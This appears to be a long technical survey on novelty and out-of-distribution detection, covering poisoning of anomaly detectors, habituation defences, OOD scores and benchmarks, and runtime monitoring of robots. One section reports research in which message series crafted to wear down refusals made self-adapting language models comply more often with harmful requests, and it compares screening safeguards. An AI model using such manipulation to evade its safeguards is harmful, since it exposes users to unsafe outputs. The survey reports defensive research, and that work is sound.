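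*ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) examines what happens if someone adds traffic during the training week. The extra variation tilts the learned directions, so a later flood of traffic leaves a smaller remainder. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011), a later account of the study, reports that 10% more traffic on the affected links raised the miss rate from 3.67% to 28%.

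Spreading the change over several weeks made it harder to notice. An early summary, *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008), reports a miss rate of 50% after three weeks, with the added volume growing by 5% a week. Removing flagged data before retraining did not prevent this, because each week's model had learned from the previous week's manipulated traffic.

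Rubinstein and colleagues' defence replaces variance with a measure based on medians. If the readings are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, changing the 5 to 100 raises the mean from 3 to 22, but the median stays at 3 and the typical distance from it doesn't change. A few extreme readings therefore have little influence on the learned directions, though this protection fails once most of the readings have changed. The new detector was much harder to mislead than the old one and performed almost as well when nobody manipulated the data.

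### Language models that learn during a conversation

Researchers have recently found similar problems in models that update themselves during use, a technique called test-time adaptation. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) points out that such models rely on unlabelled inputs being trustworthy. If several users share a model, one user's inputs can change its predictions for the others. *FedPoisonTTP* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which a few manipulated inputs substantially reduced an adapting model's accuracy.

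*Adaptation or Poisoning?* (Feng, Qu and colleagues, 2026) compared adapting and frozen versions of four language models. After each user message, the adapting version updated a small set of extra weights to better predict similar text, and it kept the changes until the conversation ended. Both versions received the same 100 series of messages. Each series was designed to weaken the model's refusals and ended with a harmful request.

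On average, the adapting models complied with the final request 13 percentage points more often than the frozen models. When the researchers sampled ten answers to each request and counted the requests with at least one harmful answer, the difference was 22 points. On this measure, Llama-3.1-8B scored 20% when frozen and 51% when adapting. The frozen models also failed, which shows that the conversation alone caused some of the failures and learning caused more.

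The increase also depended on the text the models learned from. In another test, the models answered the same messages but updated their weights on unrelated or harmless text, and most of the increase disappeared.

Feng and colleagues also tested two safeguards. A separate safety model that screened incoming messages flagged every series before its final request. They tried a detector based on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, on only one model, and it flagged none of the successful manipulations. Screening judges whether a message is harmful, so an unsafe message can be flagged even if it is predictable.

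### Four defences on one example

The single-centre detector makes it possible to compare defences directly. Suppose again that r = 1, η = 0.01 and a hazard raises the reading by 0.005 each time. The reading becomes dangerous at 3 radii from the original centre, which it reaches at reading 600. In a second case, a harmless change has the same speed but stops at 1.2 radii. The formulas give these results:

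| Detector | First alarm for the hazard | Alarms for the harmless change |
|---|---|---|
| Adapting, no defence | Never | None |
| With a frozen reference | Reading 201 | Permanent |
| Learning only from confirmed readings | Reading 201 | Until a person has confirmed about 19 |
| With total drift capped at 1.5 radii | Reading 501 | None |
| With a fixed alarm at 3 radii | Reading 600 | None |

**A frozen reference** is a copy of the original detector that runs beside the adapting one. An alarm from the frozen copy alone suggests slow change, while an alarm from both suggests sudden change. The drawback is that after any large harmless change, the frozen copy keeps raising alarms until someone updates it. Automatic updates would remove the protection. If the program replaced the reference with the adapting centre every 50 readings, the hazard would never be more than about 0.75 radii from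 it, too close to set off an alarm.

**Learning only from confirmed-safe inputs** stops the centre from following the hazard if people judge correctly, but it takes a lot of their time, because one kilometre of corridor produces about 10,000 sonar readings. A person could instead confirm each new node of a growing network. In Pitonakova and Bullock's simulated corridor, that would have meant about 46 decisions for the Rapid Growth network and 305 for the specialist. The program would then have to stop confirmed nodes from moving, or they could drift.

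Malware detection shows the limits of this defence. In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) simulated a company that checks the most unusual files and retrains its detectors on recent data. In most experiments, people could check only 500 of the several thousand files that arrived each month. Gradual change is hard to catch this way because each new file looks much like the last. Harmless files could mislead the retrained system even when they were labelled correctly. More manipulation sometimes worked less well because the drift detector rated heavily altered files as unusual.

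**A cap on total drift** lets the detector adapt, but only up to a fixed distance from its starting point. With a cap of B, the detector cannot accept anything further than B + r from the original centre. If the nearest known hazard is 3 radii away, B must be below 2 radii. A cap of zero freezes the detector. The drawbacks are that harmless changes beyond the cap cause permanent alarms, and that the designer has to know roughly where the hazards lie. A hazard only 1.2 radii away would leave the detector almost no room to adapt.

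**Exempting hazards from habituation** means certain inputs always raise an alarm, such as gas above a set concentration or contact with the robot's bumper. In a habituating map, the program can hold the connections of hazard nodes at 1. Of the four defences, only this one also works for a hazard that was present during training. But it covers only hazards the designer has thought of, and the agent never habituates to false alarms. If steam from a kettle sets off the smoke alarm every morning, people may start to ignore the alarm.

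### Strong stimuli and sensitisation

Animals have a partial exemption of this kind, since very intense stimuli may produce no noticeable habituation. Smart and colleagues give their minimal model a similar property with an input gate, which replaces the input u to the memory with

h(u) = 2u/(1 + u^N)

Above a strength of about 1, stronger inputs then fill the memory less. With N = 2 and the constants used earlier (β = 0.5, λ = 0.1), the response to a constant input of 1 falls to 4% of its initial size, compared with 21% for an input of 5 and 80% for an input of 20. This helps only if dangerous inputs are strong, but carbon monoxide has no smell, and a failing bearing may at first vibrate only slightly.

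Repetition can also strengthen a response. To explain this, Groves and Thompson (1970), in *Habituation*, proposed that repeated stimulation drives two independent processes: habituation, which lowers the response, and sensitisation, which raises it. The observed behaviour is their combined effect. According to *Nonassociative learning as gated neural integrator and differentiator in stimulus-response pathways*, habituation in this theory weakens the direct path from stimulus to response, while sensitisation acts through a separate system that sets the animal's general arousal. Animals typically habituate to a gentle touch and become sensitised by an electric shock.

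The theory could also explain Davis and Wagner's finding that animals trained with strong sounds later showed the greater loss of response. Florida State University lecture slides suggest that an intense stimulus adds sensitisation without necessarily reducing habituation. If so, sensitisation hides habituation to a danger until the arousal wears off, but does not prevent it. The theory is still partly disputed, because Steiner and Barry found evidence against its account of dishabituation.

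Sensitisation can also depend on consequences. EBSCO's *Animal habituation and sensitization* describes how an animal that is getting used to a stimulus responds more strongly than before if pain follows it. A robot could copy this by restoring the connection of the node that won just before a collision and stopping that node from habituating.

Copying general arousal would be less precise. Suppose that after a collision the program adds 0.5 to every novelty value, an increase that fades with a time constant of 100 readings. A familiar stretch of wall with a value of 0.05 would then exceed the alarm threshold of 0.4 for about 36 readings, or 3.6 metres of false alarms. Both methods also need a sensor that registers harm soon enough for the program to link it to its cause, which is possible with a collision but not with slow corrosion.

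## How out-of-distribution detection works in machine learning

An image classifier trained on cats, dogs and trucks gives every picture one of those three labels, even a picture of an aeroplane, and sometimes does so with high confidence. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection adds a second output that indicates whether the classifier's training gives it any basis for an answer. Most detectors are frozen. They calculate a score from the trained model and compare it with a fixed threshold.

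Safety researchers took up the problem because a confident wrong answer can lead to a harmful action. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Dario Amodei and colleagues describe speech recognisers trained on clean recordings that did badly on noisy ones but were often still highly confident. They also describe a cleaning robot that has learned to use harsh materials on factory floors and could do a lot of damage with them in an office. If a detector flagged the office as unfamiliar, the robot could stop or ask for help.

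### Scores from the classifier's output

A classifier with K classes first produces K numbers, f₁ to f_K, called logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

p_k = e^(f_k) / Σ e^(f_j)

The simplest score is the largest of these probabilities. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed it in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) and found that it tends to be lower for OOD and misclassified inputs than for correctly classified ones.

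Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, use the logits directly. Their energy score, in its simplest form, is

log Σ e^(f_j)

This is the negative of a quantity that physicists call free energy. Low energy therefore means familiar, as it does in a Hopfield network.

The two scores can disagree. For the logits (5, 1, 0), the exponentials are 148.4, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 152.1. The top probability is 148.4/152.1, and the energy score is the logarithm of 152.1. The same calculation for (10, 9, 0) gives the second row:

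| Logits | Top probability | Energy score |
|---|---|---|
| (5, 1, 0) | 0.98 | 5.0 |
| (10, 9, 0) | 0.73 | 10.3 |

The top probability depends only on the differences between the logits, so it is low whenever the two largest logits are close. The energy score depends on how large the logits are. A photo of a cat beside a dog might produce logits of (10, 9, 0), because both animals are plainly visible, while a strange object that looks faintly like a cat might produce (5, 1, 0). Top probability would then rank the strange object as more familiar, while energy would correctly rank the photo as more familiar.

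Liu and colleagues give an example in which the top probability barely distinguishes a familiar image from an unfamiliar one. A classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos of animals and vehicles, gave a top probability of 1.0 to a CIFAR-10 photo and 0.99 to a picture of a house number. The energy scores for the same two images were 11.19 and 7.11.

They also argue that training raises the energy score of familiar inputs, so that it follows their probability density. The mathematics only partly supports this. The training loss depends only on the probabilities, and adding 10 to all three logits raises the energy score by 10 without changing the probabilities. The loss therefore does not determine the overall level of the logits. Only a test can show whether familiar inputs get higher levels, and if they do, the cause must be the structure of the network and the course of its training.

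### Distance and reconstruction

The layer before the logits represents each input as a vector of features, z. A detector can check whether z is close to the feature vectors of the training examples.

The Mahalanobis score, from *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018), measures the distance to the nearest class average:

s(x) = −min_c (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

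Here μ_c is the average feature list of class c, and Σ measures how much the features vary around these averages. Dividing by this variation gives more weight to deviations in directions where familiar inputs vary little. Suppose two independent features have variances of 4 and 0.25. An input 2 units from the average along the first feature has a squared distance of 4/4 = 1, while an input 2 units away along the second has a squared distance of 4/0.25 = 16.

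The Mahalanobis score treats each class as a single cloud with one centre. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) drops this assumption and uses the distance to the k-th closest training example:

s(x) = −‖z − z₍k₎‖

A k-nearest-neighbor detector first scales all feature vectors to length 1. With k = 1, it scores an input by its distance to the nearest training example. This resembles the distance to the winning node in a growing network, except that the detector stores the training examples themselves and never moves them.

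A third kind of score needs no classifier. Like the camera robot's incremental analysis, it uses the reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖², where x̂ is the model's reconstruction of the input x. The method fails if the model can also reconstruct unfamiliar inputs. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) report such a failure for the Diffusion Transformer, an image generator that learns to remove noise from pictures. Its denoising error did not separate unfamiliar images from familiar ones.

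### Choosing a threshold and counting errors

Designers usually set the threshold using only familiar data. They score familiar inputs that were held out of training and choose the threshold that accepts 95% of them. The false alarm rate is then 5%, provided that the familiar inputs encountered in use resemble the held-out inputs.

The share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts at this threshold is called FPR@95, short for the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%. "Positive" here means familiar, so a false positive is an unfamiliar input that the detector fails to flag. A detector that scored inputs at random would have an FPR@95 of 95%.

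The other common measure, AUROC, needs no threshold. It is the probability that a random familiar input scores higher than a random unfamiliar one, with ties counting half, so guessing gives 0.5. If three familiar inputs score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 and two unfamiliar ones score 0.7 and 0.3, the familiar input scores higher in five of the six pairs, and the AUROC is 0.83.

Miss rate and AUROC can lead to different conclusions about the same detector. Liu and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 classifier on six sets of OOD images. Replacing the top probability with the energy score cut the average miss rate from 51% to 33%, but raised the average AUROC only from 90.9% to 91.9%. On one set, photos of textures, the miss rate fell from 59% to 53% while the AUROC worsened from 88.5% to 85.2%. AUROC averages over every threshold, including ones that produce far too many false alarms for practical use.

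Neither measure reflects how rare OOD inputs are. If 1% of inputs are OOD and a detector misses 33% of them at this threshold, only about one in eight of its alarms is correct.

### When unfamiliar images look more likely

In 1994, Christopher Bishop proposed scoring an input by the probability density, or likelihood, that a model of the training data assigns to it, which seems the most natural choice. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested this score in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* with Glow, a normalizing flow. A flow converts images into simple random numbers by reversible steps, which makes the exact likelihood of any image easy to calculate.

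The table gives the results in bits per dimension, roughly the number of bits the model needs to encode each pixel value. Fewer bits mean a higher likelihood.

| Training images | New images of the same kind | Images from another dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | 2.96 | 1.83 (handwritten digits) |
| Animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) | 3.46 | 2.39 (house numbers) |

In both cases, the model assigned higher likelihood to images unlike its training data than to images similar to it. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so a gap of 1.07 bits per value adds up to about 3,300 bits. At that average gap, the density of a house-number image is about 2³³⁰⁰ times that of a CIFAR-10 photo. Two other types of generative model failed in the same way. However, a flow trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 photos.

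Nalisnick and colleagues traced the effect, in a simplified flow, to the means and variances of the two datasets and the curvature of the model. To see why variance matters, suppose an image's 3,072 pixel values are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The log density of an image is a constant minus half the sum of its squared pixel values, so a typical image has a log density about 1,536 below the constant. An image with the same mean but a quarter of the variance is only 384 below it. A uniformly grey image, with every value at 0, has the highest density, yet random sampling from this distribution would never produce an image that was even nearly grey.

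In *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) found that flows fail because they learn correlations between neighbouring pixels, which are much the same in most images, instead of what the images depict. Changing the architecture to favour content improved detection.

A third explanation, from *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024), is that a region can have very high density and still contain almost no probability if it is thin enough. In the paper's example, most of the data lie on a flat sheet of width σ and thickness ε, and a share δ lies along a thread of length σ and thickness ε. With σ = 1, ε = 0.0001 and δ = 0.001, the centre of the thread is ten times as dense as the centre of the sheet, although only one sample in a thousand comes from the thread. Simple images,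 like points on the thread, have fewer ways to vary. This would also explain why the failure occurs when a model trained on complex data is given simpler unfamiliar data, but not the reverse. The paper's detector therefore accepts an input only if its likelihood is high and the model's density spreads out in many directions around it. It matched or beat earlier methods that used the same generative models.

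These accounts are compatible. Kirichenko and colleagues explain why a model assigns high density to unfamiliar images, and Kamkari and colleagues explain how it can do so without ever generating such images.

Li and colleagues have a more basic objection, which would apply to a perfect model too. Whether an input x is OOD depends on the ratio

p(x | OOD) / p(x)

and a model of familiar data supplies only the denominator. In their example, familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar ones a bell curve centred on 2, both with a variance of 1. The true density of the familiar data gives an AUROC of 0.86. A wildly wrong model, centred far to the left, gives 0.92, because it simply ranks larger numbers as less familiar.

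However, the wrong model does better only because the unfamiliar inputs happen to be on the right. If they were centred on −2, its AUROC would be 0.08, while the true density would still achieve 0.86. The true density is therefore the better choice for someone who does not know where the unfamiliar inputs will appear. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) proves a version of this for OOD inputs that are spread uniformly. The likelihood is then the best possible score, because the numerator of the ratio is the same for every input. But whether inputs are spread uniformly depends on how they are described. Images spread evenly over all possible pixel values are nearly all random noise, and they are not spread evenly over a classifier's features.

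### What a detector cannot learn from familiar data

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, worked out when detection is impossible in principle. An earlier version, *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), won an outstanding paper award at the machine learning conference NeurIPS. They call detection learnable if some algorithm, given more and more familiar examples, approaches the best result that its set of candidate detectors allows. The gap between the algorithm's result and the best one has to shrink at a guaranteed rate for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions under consideration.

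The first obstacle to detection is that familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap. Suppose familiar inputs are A or B, unfamiliar inputs are B or C, and the two options are equally likely in each case. A detector should accept A and reject C, but the right decision on B depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are. Accepting B causes fewer errors if unfamiliar inputs make up less than half of all inputs, and rejecting it causes fewer if they make up more than half. The training data contain only familiar inputs, so they are the same in both situations, and no algorithm can make the right decision in both.

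AUROC does not depend on how common unfamiliar inputs are, but overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is a problem for it too. If familiar inputs are again A or B, the best ranking puts A below B when unfamiliar inputs are always A, and B below A when they are always B. Fang and colleagues prove that detection is unlearnable over all possible distributions if any two candidate scores can rank a pair of inputs in opposite orders. Ruling out such scores leaves hardly anything to learn.

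Removing the overlap is not enough. Detection remains unlearnable if three conditions hold:

- the candidate detectors have a finite VC dimension, a standard measure of how complex a set of functions is
- for every input, at least one candidate would flag it
- there is no limit to how many different inputs a candidate can accept

Ordinary neural networks generally meet the first condition, which makes learning possible in normal classification. In out-of-distribution detection it is an obstacle, because any finite training set leaves countless inputs unseen. Each of these could be in or out of distribution, and a limited set of detectors cannot fit every way of dividing them.

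For fully connected networks, Fang and colleagues show that detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are too many of them for it to help in practice. Even a small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels can take about 10⁷³⁹⁸ forms. For AUROC, learning fails once there are more than about (28d + 14) log(14d + 7) possible inputs, where d is the VC dimension of the set of rankings.

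Detection becomes possible when the range of situations is narrower. When the number of familiar distributions is finite, a single detector must come close to the best result on the familiar data and on every unfamiliar distribution that might occur. A detector can meet this requirement when the unfamiliar images differ clearly from the training set in both subject and style. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

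Uniform learnability is demanding because one guaranteed rate has to cover all cases. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) also considers non-uniform learnability, in which the amount of data needed may vary from case to case. Under this definition, OOD detection becomes learnable in several cases where it was not before, and the paper gives algorithms for the learnable cases.

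### The wrong-question argument

Li and colleagues extend their objection to classifiers. A feature-based score measures whether an input's features are unusual, and a logit-based score measures whether the classifier's prediction is uncertain. Neither measures whether the input comes from a different distribution.

In one experiment on feature-based detection, a network learned to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and was then shown dogs. Its training had not required features that separate dogs from cats, and the features of the two overlapped almost completely. The Mahalanobis score detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

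Larger networks have richer features, but the detector cannot identify which ones matter. Li and colleagues took four networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photos in 1,000 classes, and selected the feature directions that worked best for a particular OOD dataset. This raised the Mahalanobis score's AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. The directions that helped with one dataset made detection worse on others, so a designer could not choose them in advance.

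Scores computed from a classifier's logits can flag familiar images as unfamiliar and miss unfamiliar ones. Many ImageNet photos show several objects, and classifiers are rightly unsure which one to name. The scores barely separated these familiar photos from unfamiliar ones, with an AUROC of about 0.6. Classifiers were also as confident about pictures of striped textures, which belong to no ImageNet class, as about familiar images.

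They then examined the usual remedies:

- **Training on outliers**, so that the classifier becomes unsure about them, improved detection of most new classes. But the classifier's accuracy on altered versions of familiar images fell by more than 10%.
- **Measuring uncertainty about the model itself**, for instance by comparing several networks, works less well as training data accumulate. With unlimited data the networks would all agree, though unfamiliar inputs would still exist.
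- **An extra class for "anything else"** worked only when the examples in it resembled the unfamiliar inputs that came later.
- **Larger models** helped slowly. The largest, trained on data from across the internet, still had what Li and colleagues call an irreducible error of more than 5% on a hard ImageNet test.

Calling this error "irreducible" is too strong, because the estimate comes from a linear classifier trained on both familiar and unfamiliar features, and a more flexible classifier might separate them better. A score can also be useful without directly measuring whether an input comes from a different distribution, since inputs that produce strange features often do.

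The most direct response so far, Balachandran's *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026), supports part of the argument but also shows that a mistake in the test can look like a fundamental failure of the detector. Balachandran tested a detector on scanned documents and got an AUROC of 0.326, far worse than guessing. The supposedly unfamiliar class, memos, was in the model's training data, and the detector's model of normality included it. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the model, the same detector scored 0.911. A check of 24 standard benchmark pairs flagged only one as suspicious, and Balachandran attributes that result to the pair's intrinsic difficulty.

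In 19 corrected tests, a reader trained on labelled examples of both familiar and novel data still distinguished them far better than any detector that had seen only familiar data. Balachandran interprets this as the gap that Li and colleagues describe. Some gap is unavoidable, though, because it is easier to look for something after seeing examples of it. The result shows that the model contains information that separates novel from familiar data, but that familiar data alone are not enough to locate it.

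Li and colleagues recommend deciding first whether a system should detect a change or cope with it. A hospital, for example, may want a model to read scans from a new machine correctly rather than flag them all. For detection, they want methods that directly estimate the probability that an input came from a different source, but they do not provide one.

### Results on current benchmarks

OpenOOD, the most widely used test suite, pairs each training set with test images at two levels of difficulty. As *Towards Open World Detection* (2025) explains, near-OOD images show new classes similar to the familiar ones, while far-OOD images differ much more in content or style. For CIFAR-10, the near sets include other small photos of objects, and the far sets include handwritten digits and textures. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) adds an "extreme" level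 and two newer suites, OpenMIBOOD and ICONIC-444. It also searches for new detector settings on each suite, because most detectors had been tuned on everyday photos.

No single score detects out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs best on every dataset. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that its method was the only one to rank in the top three on each of OpenOOD's four training sets. The method used some OOD images to choose its settings, as the OpenOOD protocol allows, but a robot's designer may have no such images.

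The most demanding recent test comes from Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*. They searched ImageNet's own validation set for photos that belong to none of its 1,000 classes, such as a Denison barb, a small fish, that carried the label "electric ray". Annotators checked each candidate against similar classes and kept 655 images. The table shows results for EVA02-L, the most accurate classifier they tested, with the best of 21 scores for each dataset:

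| OOD images | Miss rate (FPR@95) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Plants (iNaturalist) | 1.2% | 99.8% |
| OpenImage-O | 5.8% | 98.8% |
| NINCO | 16.9% | 96.7% |
| ImageNet-OOD | 18.8% | 96.2% |
| SSB hard | 33.1% | 92.7% |
| IN1k-OOD | 48.2% | 83.3% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 65.0% | 84.2% |

Detectors catch nearly all clearly different images but miss most of the mislabelled ones. These figures are optimistic, because the researchers picked the best score for each dataset after seeing the results. Some of the older datasets also contain images that do belong to ImageNet classes, so a detector that correctly accepts them is marked wrong. NINCO and ImageNet-OOD have had such images removed.

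The new test is hard partly by design. It uses only images that the people who built ImageNet had accepted as belonging to one of the classes. Because the images come from the same collection as the training photos, a detector can't rely on differences in photographic style. But the training photos went through the same process, so they probably include some barbs labelled as rays. The images in Fi-ImageNet-1k may therefore be outside the classes but still within the training distribution, and a detector that classifies them as familiar is not entirely wrong.

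### Vision-language models and names for the unfamiliar

Vision-language models such as CLIP learn from images and their captions. They turn an image and a piece of text into lists of numbers whose similarity shows how well the two match. To classify a photo, a user supplies a list of class names and picks the one that matches the photo best. An image is then "in-distribution" if it belongs to one of the named classes, regardless of what the model saw in training.

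A basic detector, called MCM, applies the softmax function to the similarities and takes the top probability. A newer approach, NegLabel, adds names of things outside the classes. If a(x, t) = e^(similarity/0.01) for image x and name t, the score is

s(x) = Σ a(x, class names) / [Σ a(x, class names) + Σ a(x, other names)]

Suppose a photo of a barb has a similarity of 0.28 to "electric ray" and 0.25 to the closest of the other names, with all the rest negligible. The score is 0.95, so the detector accepts the photo. If someone adds "Denison barb" to the other names and the photo's similarity to it is 0.30, the score drops to about 0.12.

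The choice of names matters a great deal. Rozumnyi and colleagues compared several ways of choosing them on eight vision-language models:

| Other names | Average miss rate |
|---|---|
| None (best score based on class names alone) | 77.8% |
| Dictionary words unlike any class | 74.6% |
| Outlier categories suggested by a language model | 70.2% |
| Close relatives of each class, from a language model | 58.6% |
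| The correct names of the test objects | 13.8% |

Dictionary words chosen for being far from every class are unlikely to include a barb. Using a language model to generate 20 close relatives of each class worked better, and the best model then missed about 51%, compared with 64% for the best ordinary classifier. The last row shows that the models can distinguish most of these objects when given the right words, although this method is unusable as a detector because it requires knowing the answers. The result agrees with Li and colleagues' finding that detectors lack information about what to look for.

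Researchers are now trying to generate better guesses about what outliers might look like. *Vision Also You Need* (2026) does this with models that take images as well as text. *OpenHAIV* (2025) describes OpenOOD-VLM, an extension of OpenOOD for this family of methods.

A large model that answers free-form questions about images has no list of classes, and its training data may cover much of the web. *OODBench* (2026) counts a dataset as OOD for such a model if its content is estimated to have almost no overlap with the model's training data, and also checks that the model does worse on it.

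### Text and large language models

Li and colleagues tested BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. It judged 96% of familiar sentence pairs correctly. On two other datasets, the scores based on its confidence had miss rates above 95% and 92%, about the same as random scores. One of these datasets, SNLI, uses different sentences for the same task, so the model's confident answers could well have been correct.

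Large language models assign a probability to any text, which invites the likelihood score and its problems. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes a method by Zhang and colleagues that instead compares two versions of a model, one before and one after fine-tuning on the familiar texts. The score can be written as

log p_fine-tuned(x) − log p_pre-trained(x)

Suppose the familiar texts are insurance claims. A typical claim might have a log probability of −60 under the fine-tuned model and −90 under the original, which gives a score of 30. The greeting "good morning" might have log probabilities of −8 and −7, which gives a score of −1. Plain likelihood would rank the greeting as far more familiar because it is short and common. Subtracting the original model's log probability cancels out whatever makes a text probable in general. The score is also an attempt to approximate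 the ratio Li and colleagues call for, using the original model in place of the unknown OOD distribution. It should work less well on unfamiliar texts that resemble claims more than ordinary writing, such as claims for a kind of insurance the company does not sell.

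## Monitoring for unfamiliar situations in agents that act

Unlike an image classifier's answers, a robot's actions affect its next input. If a robot arm reaches slightly too far, its camera may show a view that never occurred in training, which can lead to a worse movement and an even stranger view. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, argue that a detector for such an agent has to be tested on whole sequences of observations and actions. The agent also needs a way to respond when the detector raises an alarm, and a poor response can do more harm than the failure it was meant to prevent.

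### A familiar floor that has become slippery

Suppose a delivery robot crosses a familiar floor that is wet but looks the same as usual on camera. The robot brakes from 50 cm per second. On a dry floor, its speed would fall to 30 cm per second within one time step, but this time it falls only to 45.

The robot has often travelled at 50 and at 45 cm per second, and it has often braked, so only the combination is new. A detector that scores each observation separately, for instance by its Mahalanobis distance from the training data, would not flag it. To detect the new combination, a detector has to score the whole transition, which consists of a state, an action and the next state.

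The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) calls this a semantic shift, because the environment now responds differently to the same action. One of its examples is a change in tyre friction. In a sensory shift, such as nightfall, the observations change but the environment works as before.

### Checking what an action did

The most direct method is to learn a dynamics model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action, and to measure how wrong it is. The probabilistic ensemble dynamics model, or PEDM, trains several networks on normal data and draws several predictions ŝ from each. Its score is the smallest squared error:

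z = min ‖s′ − ŝ‖²

Here s′ is the state that actually followed. Taking the minimum avoids false alarms when an action has several normal outcomes, because one close prediction is enough.

Ensemble disagreement, which is also used for exploration bonuses, instead uses the variance of the predictions as the score. If three networks predict speeds of 29, 30 and 31 after the robot brakes on the wet floor, and its actual speed is 45, the smallest squared error is (45 − 31)² = 196. The variance of the predictions is only 0.67, because the networks all learned on dry floors and make similar wrong predictions. Disagreement may rise only later, if the robot slides into a state it has never been in.

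Small errors may become convincing only when they persist. The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, adds them up:

g ← max(0, g + e − ν − k)

Here e is the latest error, ν is its normal average and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. With ν = 1 and k = 0.5, a lasting rise in the error to 2 adds 0.5 to the running total at each step, so the total reaches an alarm threshold of 5 after ten steps. A single error of 4 adds 2.5, which the next five normal steps remove.

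Mittag and colleagues tested eight detectors on a simulated moon lander with nine kinds of fault. The fault most like a slippery floor multiplied every change in the lander's state by a constant, as a change in friction or mass might. PEDM separated faulty from normal steps best, with an AUROC of 0.93, but took an average of 297 of the remaining 334 steps to raise an alarm. A detector based on simple statistics over a time window had an AUROC of 0.90 and took 27 steps.

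The main reason was PEDM's threshold. PEDM raised an alarm only when a score exceeded the highest it had given to any held-out normal transition, while most of the other detectors used a high percentile of normal scores. A detector can rank transitions well and still fail to raise an alarm in time if its threshold is too high.

Scores also drift without a fault, because a dynamics model may make larger errors late in a run. This drift inflates a detector's measured performance when scores after a fault are compared with scores before it. One detector had an AUROC of 0.90 on that comparison, but only 0.54 when Mittag and colleagues compared each faulty step with the same step of a fault-free run.

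Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, used this fairer comparison on fifteen detectors in six simulated environments, with ten trained agents in each. Their own detector, ACTI, has one model that predicts the next state and another that works backwards to the previous one. It compares how well the two models fit each transition, measures how far the result is from normal for that time step, and averages over 20 steps. The table shows five of the detectors:

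| Detector | AUROC | Normal steps flagged when 95% of faulty steps are | Mean delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACTI | 0.958 | 12.8% | 11.1 |
| PEDM | 0.917 | 22.0% | 12.5 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.864 | 34.5% | 27.1 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.827 | 38.5% | 53.1 |
| CUSUM | 0.740 | 50.5% | 182.5 |

The delays come from a different threshold, at which each of these detectors flagged about 5% of normal steps. That rate is high for a robot, since at ten steps per second it means one false flag every two seconds on average. The high rate also makes the delays look better than they are, because an alarm that went off at random on 5% of steps would have a mean delay of only 19 steps.

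Averaging over a longer window improves accuracy but delays the alarm. At medium fault severity, lengthening the window from one step to 20 raised ACTI's AUROC from 0.93 to 0.97 and its delay from 2.2 to 6.2 steps. A version without the backward model had about the same AUROC and raised the alarm two steps sooner, and Mittag and colleagues recommend that version.

These results provide little evidence about detecting slippery floors. Three of the four faults in the main comparison altered the recorded observations after the run, and the fourth was a stuck motor. Changes in dynamics could not be set up reliably in every environment, though ACTI reached 0.96 on one such change in a simulated pendulum.

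A much simpler detector may be enough for some purposes. In *DEEDEE*, Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025) use only the mean of an episode and its similarity to a summary of the training data. They report accuracy about five percentage points above strong alternatives, with roughly 1/600 of the computation.

### Predicting when a robot will fail

Many robots now run policies that are learned from human demonstrations and turn camera images directly into movements. Such a policy often works with an unfamiliar cup or table, so a pure novelty detector raises many needless alarms. The policy can also fail in a familiar scene. Robot failure detectors are therefore designed to predict whether the task will fail.

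*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) presents FIPER, which raises an alarm only if the observations are unfamiliar and the policy's actions are also uncertain. It measures unfamiliarity with random network distillation, which is also used as an exploration bonus, and trains it only on successful runs. To measure uncertainty, it samples many possible movements from the policy and calculates their entropy.

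Entropy works better here than variance. If half the sampled movements go left around an obstacle and half go right, the variance is large even though the policy has only two clear plans. When the movements are sorted into bins, the two plans have an entropy of 1 bit, compared with 3 bits for movements spread evenly over eight bins.

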